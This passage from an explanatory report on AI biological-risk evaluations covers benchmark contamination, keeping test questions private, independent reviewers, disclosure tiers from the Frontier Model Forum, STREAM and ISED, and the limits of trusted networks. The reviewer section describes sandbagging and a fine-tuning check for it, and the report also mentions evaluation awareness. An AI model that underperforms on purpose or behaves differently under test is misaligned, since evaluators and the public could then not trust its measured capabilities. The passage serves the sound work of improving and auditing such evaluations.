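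If the questions were public, a specialist would probably notice the mistakes in the test. The institute can find some of them privately by looking for questions on which several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the answer key. But the models may all be wrong in the same way, so a person still has to check.

Secrecy about methods causes a different problem, because readers can't tell how much a result means. Peppin and colleagues reviewed the public evidence on AI and biological risk in late 2024 and found it limited in both maturity and transparency. They compared four studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks:

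| Study | Participants | Compared with internet access alone? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | 9–12 students | No | Potential for uplift |
| RAND, 2024 | 45, with varied expertise | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100: half with biology PhDs, half undergraduates | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Not specified | Yes | "Minor uplift", statistical significance unclear |

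RAND's study did not specify which models it tested. Anthropic's model card gave neither the number of participants nor their expertise, which makes "minor uplift" almost impossible to interpret. Suppose 60% of people succeeded with the model and 40% without it. A gap that large could easily arise by chance with ten people in each group, but would be very unlikely to with 1,000 in each.

Three of the four studies also involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, perhaps because few organisations could do the work. If its marking scheme was weak, all three results could share that weakness, and their agreement would be less reassuring than it looks.

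Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, but that conclusion is now outdated. In one later study described by CSIS, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol compared with people who had only the internet, although writing a protocol is much easier than carrying it out. The review's complaint about transparency holds up better because it doesn't depend on how capable the models are. Knowing how many people took part in a trial seems unlikely to help an attacker.

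### Keeping the questions private and the method public

An institute can avoid much of this trouble by publishing how its test works and keeping the questions and answers private. Outsiders can then criticise the design, the sample size and the cut-off, but developers can't train on the questions.

Even private questions become less reliable with use, because testing a closed model often requires an institute to send its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. The institute can ask the developer to promise not to, but may be unable to check that the promise is kept. With an open-weight model, the institute can run everything on its own machines, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. It could reserve some questions for models it can run this way, or for cases where the ordinary score looks suspicious.

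### Writing new questions for each round

Writing new questions solves the problem of wear, but it is expensive. If costs are proportional to the number of questions, replacing a quarter of a test like the $400,000 VCT would cost about $100,000 each round. Evaluators could use the remaining questions to compare new models with old ones.

The mixture also gives them a way to measure contamination. A model that does much worse on the new questions may have memorised the old ones, or the new questions may just be harder. An older model, trained before anyone published the old questions, can help separate these explanations. Here is an invented example:

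| | Old questions | New questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Older model, which had seen neither set | 50% | 45% | 5 points |

The older model's drop suggests that the new questions are about 5 points harder. The other 10 points of the new model's drop may come from contamination. This is only an estimate, because harder questions may not lower both models' scores equally.

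Small tests can't detect a drop like that. If a model gets roughly half the questions right, evaluators need about 390 questions in each set for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point drop at the usual standard of statistical significance. For a 20-point drop, they need about 100. OpenAI's new version of ExploitBench used only 20 flaws, so it could rule out wholesale memorisation but not a modest amount of it.

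Peppin and colleagues want studies of biological tools to report how a model trained only on data from before a certain date performs on biology problems that go beyond that data. Laboratories keep publishing results that an existing tool can't have been trained on, and these results are a natural source of new questions.

The Federal Reserve's two-year average would be a bad way to smooth out differences between rounds of AI testing. A bank may be about as safe this year as last, but AI models improve quickly, so averaging the results for a developer's latest model with last year's would make the latest one look weaker than it is. New questions also do little to reduce evaluation awareness if they keep the old format.

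### Letting independent reviewers see everything

CSIS recommends that Congress fund access for independent evaluators. It also recommends that developers disclose enough about their methods and limitations to allow auditing, without publishing instructions for misuse. A reviewer with full access could check the questions, the answer key and the model's transcripts, then publish a verdict without revealing the questions.

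Two reviewers who work separately can also estimate how many faulty questions they have both missed. Suppose the first finds 12 and the second finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the first one's 12, so she has probably found about half of all the faulty questions, and the total is around 20. Together they have found 16, leaving about 4. The estimate assumes that the reviewers don't influence each other and that all the faulty questions are equally easy to spot. If some are hard for everyone to spot, more than 4 remain.

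Reviewers who can also fine-tune the model can check for sandbagging by training it briefly on a few correct answers and then testing it on different questions. If its score rises much more than such brief training could explain, the model probably already had the skill. This check works only if the developer allows fine-tuning, and a model whose score doesn't rise may still be sandbagging.

None of this helps much if the reviewers depend on the developer for their next contract, because they would have the same reason as Barr's banks to report only the errors that make a model look too dangerous. An institute could pay the reviewers itself and offer them more for finding a flaw that hides a dangerous skill than for finding one that exaggerates it.

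## Which details should be public, which shared in confidence, and which withheld?

An institute that lets independent reviewers see everything still has to decide what to show everyone else. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum proposed three disclosure tiers for biological evaluations. Some details would go to the public, some to a trusted network, and some only to the people responsible for a model's safeguards.

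### The Forum's three tiers

The Forum sorts 18 kinds of information into tiers and marks eight as results-dependent, meaning their tier may change depending on what the evaluation finds.

| Tier | Usual contents | Contents that may move, depending on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question; scientific field; outline of methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; who took part; limitations | Models tested; example tasks; how evaluators calculated the results; main findings |
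| Trusted network | Detailed methods | Full threat models; detailed results and what they mean for risk; how testers enhanced the model |
| Private | Training data; private datasets | Specific weaknesses in a model |

The Forum recommends sharing information with a wider group only when evaluators are highly confident that it won't create a hazard. Evaluators can share a weakness beyond the private tier once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. They can tell the trusted network straight away that a weakness exists, provided they don't identify the model or the method.

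The Forum's advice on naming models is harder to follow because it conflicts when a released model has a serious weakness. The Forum would name a tested model if the results wouldn't help someone planning biological harm, or if the model is already publicly available, because outside security experts can then work on the problem. But it also says evaluators shouldn't publish that a particular model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. As with software flaws, the case for naming the model is stronger if the developer can still fix the weakness.

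If an evaluator decides what to publish after seeing the results, its omissions can also reveal which model is dangerous. Suppose it announces that it has tested all 20 of a year's leading models and that one is dangerous. It publishes results for 18, leaving out the dangerous one and another whose developer objected. Anyone with a list of the year's leading models can find the missing two. Each now has a 50% chance of being the dangerous one, up from 5%. The evaluator could avoid this by deciding before the tests whether to publish any names.

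The Forum reports that many experts wanted evaluators to publish their elicitation methods, meaning how they drew out a model's best performance, but there wasn't enough agreement to put this in the public tier. As a compromise, it suggests publishing the hours spent on elicitation or a general principle, such as giving the model tools, and sharing the specific techniques only within a trusted network. The hours alone are useful because a model that fails after 500 hours of expert effort is more reassuring than one that fails after five. However, readers still can't judge whether the experts spent those hours well.

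Experts also disagreed about how much a developer should disclose when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Some argue that it should disclose more in every category, because outsiders need the details to check the claim, and the details should be of little use to an attacker if the capability really is absent. This argument is persuasive because missing a dangerous capability is the error that evaluators most need to catch. However, if the claim is false, the developer will have published a detailed account of tests on a dangerous model. An independent reviewer should therefore read the material before it is published.

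By the same reasoning, a developer may say less about a model that has crossed a danger threshold, perhaps disclosing only its overall risk level. The public would then know least about the most dangerous models. The public could also learn little about a model that a developer treats as dangerous without deep testing, as OpenAI has sometimes done, because the developer makes no claim of safety for anyone to check.

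The Forum describes the tiers as the preliminary thinking of its member firms, which are AI developers. Some of its reasons for secrecy are commercial. It would keep training data private partly because of "proprietary concerns", and would restrict the details of companies' in-house benchmarks. These interests are legitimate but unrelated to biological attacks. A developer that withholds something should say which reason applies, since readers may be less willing to accept secrecy that protects a trade secret than secrecy that reduces a security risk.

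### Accounting for what a report leaves out

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more demanding standard for public reports, a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the checklist after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. Only information in the report itself counts.

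Only some of the criteria apply to any one test. For a multiple-choice benchmark with a human comparison group, 20 apply. The other eight don't, because six concern the marking of written answers and two concern tests without human results. A report that fully satisfies 12 of the 20, partly satisfies four and misses four scores 14, because each partly satisfied criterion counts as half a point. The score measures how well the developer reported the test, so a report on a badly designed test or a very dangerous model could still score 20.

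One criterion applies directly to the decision to move from quick tests to deep ones. For full credit, a developer must state which scores would suggest that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before running the test. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a company decides in advance that a score below 60%, the level of novices with at most a science degree, is strong evidence that its model lacks expert skill in laboratory troubleshooting. A score of 60% or more calls for further testing. Readers of the company's report could then check whether it followed its own rule. OpenAI's framework doesn't list its equivalent scores, and a model report that also left them out could earn at most half a point on this criterion, unless an independent party had seen them.

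STREAM also asks developers to report how long they had to interpret the results before release and whether there were notable disagreements about them. The Forum's tiers include neither detail. Publishing these details could embarrass a company that rushed a release or overruled its own biologists, but it wouldn't help an attacker, so a developer can't reasonably cite information hazards to justify withholding them.

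McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold information that could threaten national security or reveal proprietary methods. To avoid losing points, the developer must confirm in the report that it gave this specific information to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party.

They recommend redacting test questions, which lets readers learn how demanding a test is without learning the answers. Their sample redaction blanks out the subject of a hazardous question and the steps of its answer, but keeps the number of missing steps and their approximate length. They also state that the question is of about average difficulty and asks for a typical level of technical detail.

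The value of an independent party's statement depends on what it covers. "We received the full threat model" shows only that the document exists. "Two of our virologists read the full threat model and agree that the test covers its hardest step" gives readers a reason to trust the result. A developer could technically satisfy the rule with the weaker statement, so readers should look for the stronger one.

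STREAM and the Forum's tiers differ most on elicitation, because STREAM calls for developers to describe their techniques in the public report. A developer could satisfy both by publishing its general approach and the hours it spent on elicitation, sharing the techniques privately with an institute, and publishing the institute's opinion of them.

### Government guidance

The US government's advice on this subject is voluntary. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second draft of a guide to identifying and reducing misuse, and its appendix covers ways to evaluate models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a newer draft, written by CAISI and open for comment until 31 March 2026, that aims to make benchmark results more valid, transparent and reproducible. A developer that leaves out a detail either guide calls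 for doesn't have to explain why to NIST.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), deals more directly with withholding. It belongs to a series by members of an international network of government testing bodies, and its authors describe it as consistent with the newer NIST draft. Its default, the opposite of the Forum's, is that evaluators should be as open as possible. They should always state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. The Forum's tiers don't cover conflicts of interest, although a reader would want to know whether a developer had paid for the evaluation.

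ISED also recommends reporting nearly every result with a confidence interval, which is the range of scores to expect from similar sets of questions. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that gets 87 right may be no better. Publishing the interval carries no security risk and can stop readers from treating a chance difference as a warning sign.

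| | Frontier Model Forum | McCaslin and colleagues | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tests? | Biological benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies | Chemical and biological benchmarks | AI evaluations in general |
| What if the hazard is uncertain? | Keep the information within a smaller group | Leave it out, but show it to an independent party | Lean towards publishing |
| What may evaluators withhold? | Anything outside the public tier | Security risks and proprietary methods | Hazardous datasets, ways around safeguards, and questions that developers could train on |
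| How should they account for an omission? | No set procedure | Confirm who received the details and print that party's statement | Describe how they made and checked the withheld data, possibly with artificial examples |

The Canadian approach to omissions takes the least work, because the evaluator only has to describe what it is holding back, but readers have to take that description on trust. STREAM's approach gives readers a second opinion, if an institute has the staff to form one. When a government institute reports on its own tests, a sister institute in another country could provide that opinion.

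Guidance is most detailed for the cheaper tests. The international AAIMES Network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers automated evaluations but excludes red-teaming, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results. STREAM's full criteria apply only to benchmarks, though an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies. For the most expensive tests, which are also the most likely to produce hazardous findings, evaluators have mainly general principles and the tiers that developers wrote for themselves.

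These standards also barely cover how evaluators choose which models to test. An institute could list the model, the method and the limitations without explaining why it tested that model and not a similar one. This gap matters less when a developer reports on its own new model, because readers can see why it was tested. For an institute with hundreds of candidates, it would help a great deal to add a few lines on how many models it considered, which warning signs it used, where it set the cut-off, and how many flagged models it had no time to test, and such general details would be of almost no use to an attacker.

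### What evaluators publish in practice

The Global Risk Index explains how it scored capability and availability and gives the number of tools in each colour, but does not name its 57 finalists. Manlangit and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate precaution. Leaving out even the 29 tools that needed no immediate action also kept readers from identifying the dangerous ones by their absence from a published list.

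For the Risk Index Observatory, RAND plans to publish summaries and share fuller assessments with trusted governments. But the tools in the Index came from 76 countries, and RAND is unlikely to treat all of their governments as trusted. Its published plan also doesn't explain how the developer of a high-risk tool, or a website that hosts one, would learn about the rating.

Even summaries can identify a tool when readers combine them with other data. RAND wants the Observatory to highlight particular sectors and regions. The dataset Manlangit and colleagues used links only 11 protein engineering models to British institutions. If a public chart showed one Red protein engineering tool in Britain, a reader with that dataset would have a short list of candidates. RAND could prevent this by merging small groups, as statistical offices do to protect people's privacy. For example, it could report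 Europe as a whole.

The UK's AI Security Institute publishes details of its work on some dangers but not others. *Our Research Agenda* says the institute "cannot publish the full scope" of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. It reports that the institute has built more than 80 automated cyber tests, and describes how cyber and AI specialists work together to find the most a model can do. It also includes one of the criminal requests the institute puts to models, about embezzlement. For chemistry and biology, it names the risk but leaves out the details of the institute's work. This may be one reason why the institute's published findings on token budgets come from cyber tests, and why outsiders have so little comparable evidence for biology.

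NIST protects test questions differently. In a programme it launched in July 2026, developers can volunteer their models for testing on unseen data in an environment that NIST keeps separate (NIST, 2026). NIST uses the same data and scoring for every model, and the questions shouldn't end up in anyone's training set. The programme measures general performance, not dangerous capabilities. A similar arrangement could suit a hazardous biology test because the questions would never reach the developer's servers, but the developer of a closed model would have to trust the government with its model.

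Developers' own reports often omit basic details of their methods, according to McCaslin and colleagues. They use OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 to show why changes to a test need explaining. (A system card is a developer's public report on a model's abilities and risks.) OpenAI took ProtocolQA, the multiple-choice test of laboratory procedures, and made its questions open-ended so that they would be harder and more realistic. That probably improved the test, but it also meant that new scores couldn't be compared directly with earlier ones. A model that scores 60% on the open-ended version could be better or worse than the experts who scored 79% on the multiple-choice version.

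OpenAI's September 2026 account of GPT-6 Astra gives more detail about its rebuilt cyber test, but it leaves out who the experts were and what result would have cleared the model. Neither detail would have taught anyone how to attack a computer. STREAM calls for developers to report similar information, namely the qualifications of anyone who marks answers and the findings that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Its first version doesn't cover cyber, though McCaslin and colleagues think extending it would be fairly simple.

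Governments receive some of the information that developers leave out of their reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several companies already share many details of their tests with national AI institutes. Those companies could add an institute's statement to their next report with little extra work.

### What one team could not find out

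At a hackathon in April 2026, Manlangit and colleagues wanted to know whether American and British rules cover the protein engineering tools that had worried the Index's assessors. Because the finalists' names were secret, they had only their own incomplete substitute list of 361 models.

The team could link only 103 of the 361 models to a country, using the address of the scientist responsible for each paper. Of these, 42 were American and 11 British, and the team concluded that the need for rules is greater in the United States. That may be true, but more than 70% of the models had no country attached, and nobody outside the Index's team can tell how many of the American or British models were finalists. The 13 Red tools might be spread across countries quite differently.

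Their main legal finding depends much less on the missing names. They examined 18 laws, policies and guidelines, 14 from the United States and four from Britain, and found that none created an enforceable check on an AI-generated protein design before someone tries to make it. The closest American rules apply when a customer orders DNA. If no rule covers such designs, it makes little difference which tool produced them.

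The paper also has mistakes that secrecy didn't cause, such as counting five categories of tool in the Index when there are eight. The comparison between its two findings is still useful. Withholding the names barely affected its ability to answer a question about the law in general, but made it nearly impossible to work out which country had most to do. The Index's team could have helped by publishing the number of finalists in each category and large region, without naming anything.

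The hackathon team published its code but withheld the data files that link tools to risks. It also promised to discuss tools only by category, but named several well-known ones when explaining the gaps in its data. It didn't call them dangerous, and experts would already know them. Still, the slip shows how easily a name can get into a report through a passage on methods, which reviewers may check less carefully than the findings.

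### Who gets into a trusted network?

The Forum says a trusted network might include government agencies, researchers, other AI developers, important suppliers and outside organisations that help with evaluations, but it gives no rule for admitting them. In practice, whoever holds the information decides. A developer could therefore share its threat models with friendly researchers and leave out its sharpest critics.

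*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) found the same problem when outside evaluators seek access to closed models. The report was written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and draws on the views of 39 experts. As of May 2026, there was no shared international standard for such access. Decisions were ad hoc, and security expectations varied between agreements.

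Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access adds to different security risks. For evaluation data and results, they rate accidental exposure as high and deliberate weaponisation as low. Someone who leaves a folder open to the internet may therefore be a bigger worry than a spy among the reviewers. The ratings are rough expert judgements about general-purpose models. They don't cover open or specialised models, so an unpublished list of high-risk biological tools might deserve a higher rating for weaponisation.

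Hurel and colleagues recommend protections that are mostly familiar from computer security. Whoever holds the information should vet recipients, give them only what their task requires, and log what they open. Access should end automatically on a set date, and recipients should delete their copies and report any breach. Developers and evaluators are jointly responsible for most of these protections, since a secure system is little help if a reviewer copies a file onto an unprotected laptop.

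Simple arithmetic shows why the size of the network and the time limit matter. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a document in any year that they hold it. With *n* recipients who keep it for *t* years, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99^(nt).

| Recipients | Time they keep the document | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 year | 10% |
| 50 | 1 year | 39% |
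| 50 | 1 month | 4% |
| 200 | 1 year | 87% |

The 1% figure is invented, and real leaks may not be independent. One stolen password can expose a shared folder whether it has ten members or 200. But the table suggests that an institute can consult quite a large group if everyone deletes the document soon afterwards. Having them read it on the institute's own computers would be safer still.

A sensible rule is to decide what to share with each recipient by asking what they could do with it. The operators of a website that hosts biological tools need the names of the worrying ones, but not the full threat model. A company that makes DNA needs to know what kinds of design its screening might miss, but may not need to know which tool produced them. A critic checking the ratings needs to read the assessors' reasoning, but could do so with the names removed. This would let evaluators consult more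 people while limiting what each person could leak.

### Sorting an invented report

Suppose an institute reviews documents on 200 biological AI tools, flags 12 and has time to test three in depth. Tool P, which runs on its developer's servers, turns out to be harmless. Tool Q also runs on its developer's servers and has a weakness that the developer can fix. Tool R is freely downloadable, and the tests confirm a dangerous capability. The Forum's tiers would sort the report roughly like this:

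| Item in the report | Where it goes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the review and field of biology | Public | Readers need it to understand the results |
| Outline of the screen and its cut-off | Public | It describes the method without identifying a tool |
| 200 reviewed, 12 flagged, 3 tested | Public | A general finding |
| Number and qualifications of the testers | Public | Readers can judge their expertise |
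| Example task using a harmless protein | Public | It shows the difficulty without a hazardous detail |
| Limitations, including the 9 flagged tools that nobody tested | Public | Readers might otherwise think those tools were safe |
| Tool P's name and result | Public | The result gives an attacker no help |
| Hours spent on elicitation | Public | A measure of effort |
| Elicitation techniques | Trusted network | Experts disagree about publishing them |
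| Full threat model | Trusted network, or private if the possible harm is very large | It could help an attacker plan |
| Each tool's scores and the reasons for them | Trusted network | They show which tools have which capabilities |
| Names of the 9 untested tools | Trusted network | The tiers have no clear place for them |
| Tool Q's weakness | Private until the developer fixes it, or for a set period | Only a few people can act on it |
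| Tool R's name and result | Private at first | The Forum's recommendations conflict |
| Hazardous test data | Private | Recipients need a specific reason to see it |

Naming Tool P reveals less about Q and R than it would if the three came from a well-known group of leading models. Readers don't know which 200 tools the institute reviewed, so they can't identify Q and R by elimination. The institute should also publish more about how it tested P than about the other two, because it is claiming that P lacks a dangerous capability.

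Tool R is the hardest case. One of the Forum's recommendations supports naming it because it is already public, and the other supports withholding the finding because it could increase biological risk. Nobody can withdraw R now, so the case for withholding is stronger for the time being. The institute should tell R's developer, the website that hosts it and the relevant government about the finding, and set a date to review the decision. If newspapers have named the tool by then, or DNA synthesis companies have improved their screening, withholding the finding may no longer serve much purpose.

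The institute flagged the nine untested tools from a document review alone, so they need different handling. Publishing their names could direct attackers to them and unfairly damage their developers' reputations. The institute can send each developer the assessment of its tool and ask for corrections. If a developer shows that the assessors misread a paper, the institute can publish a corrected count of 11 flagged tools without having named the tool it removed.
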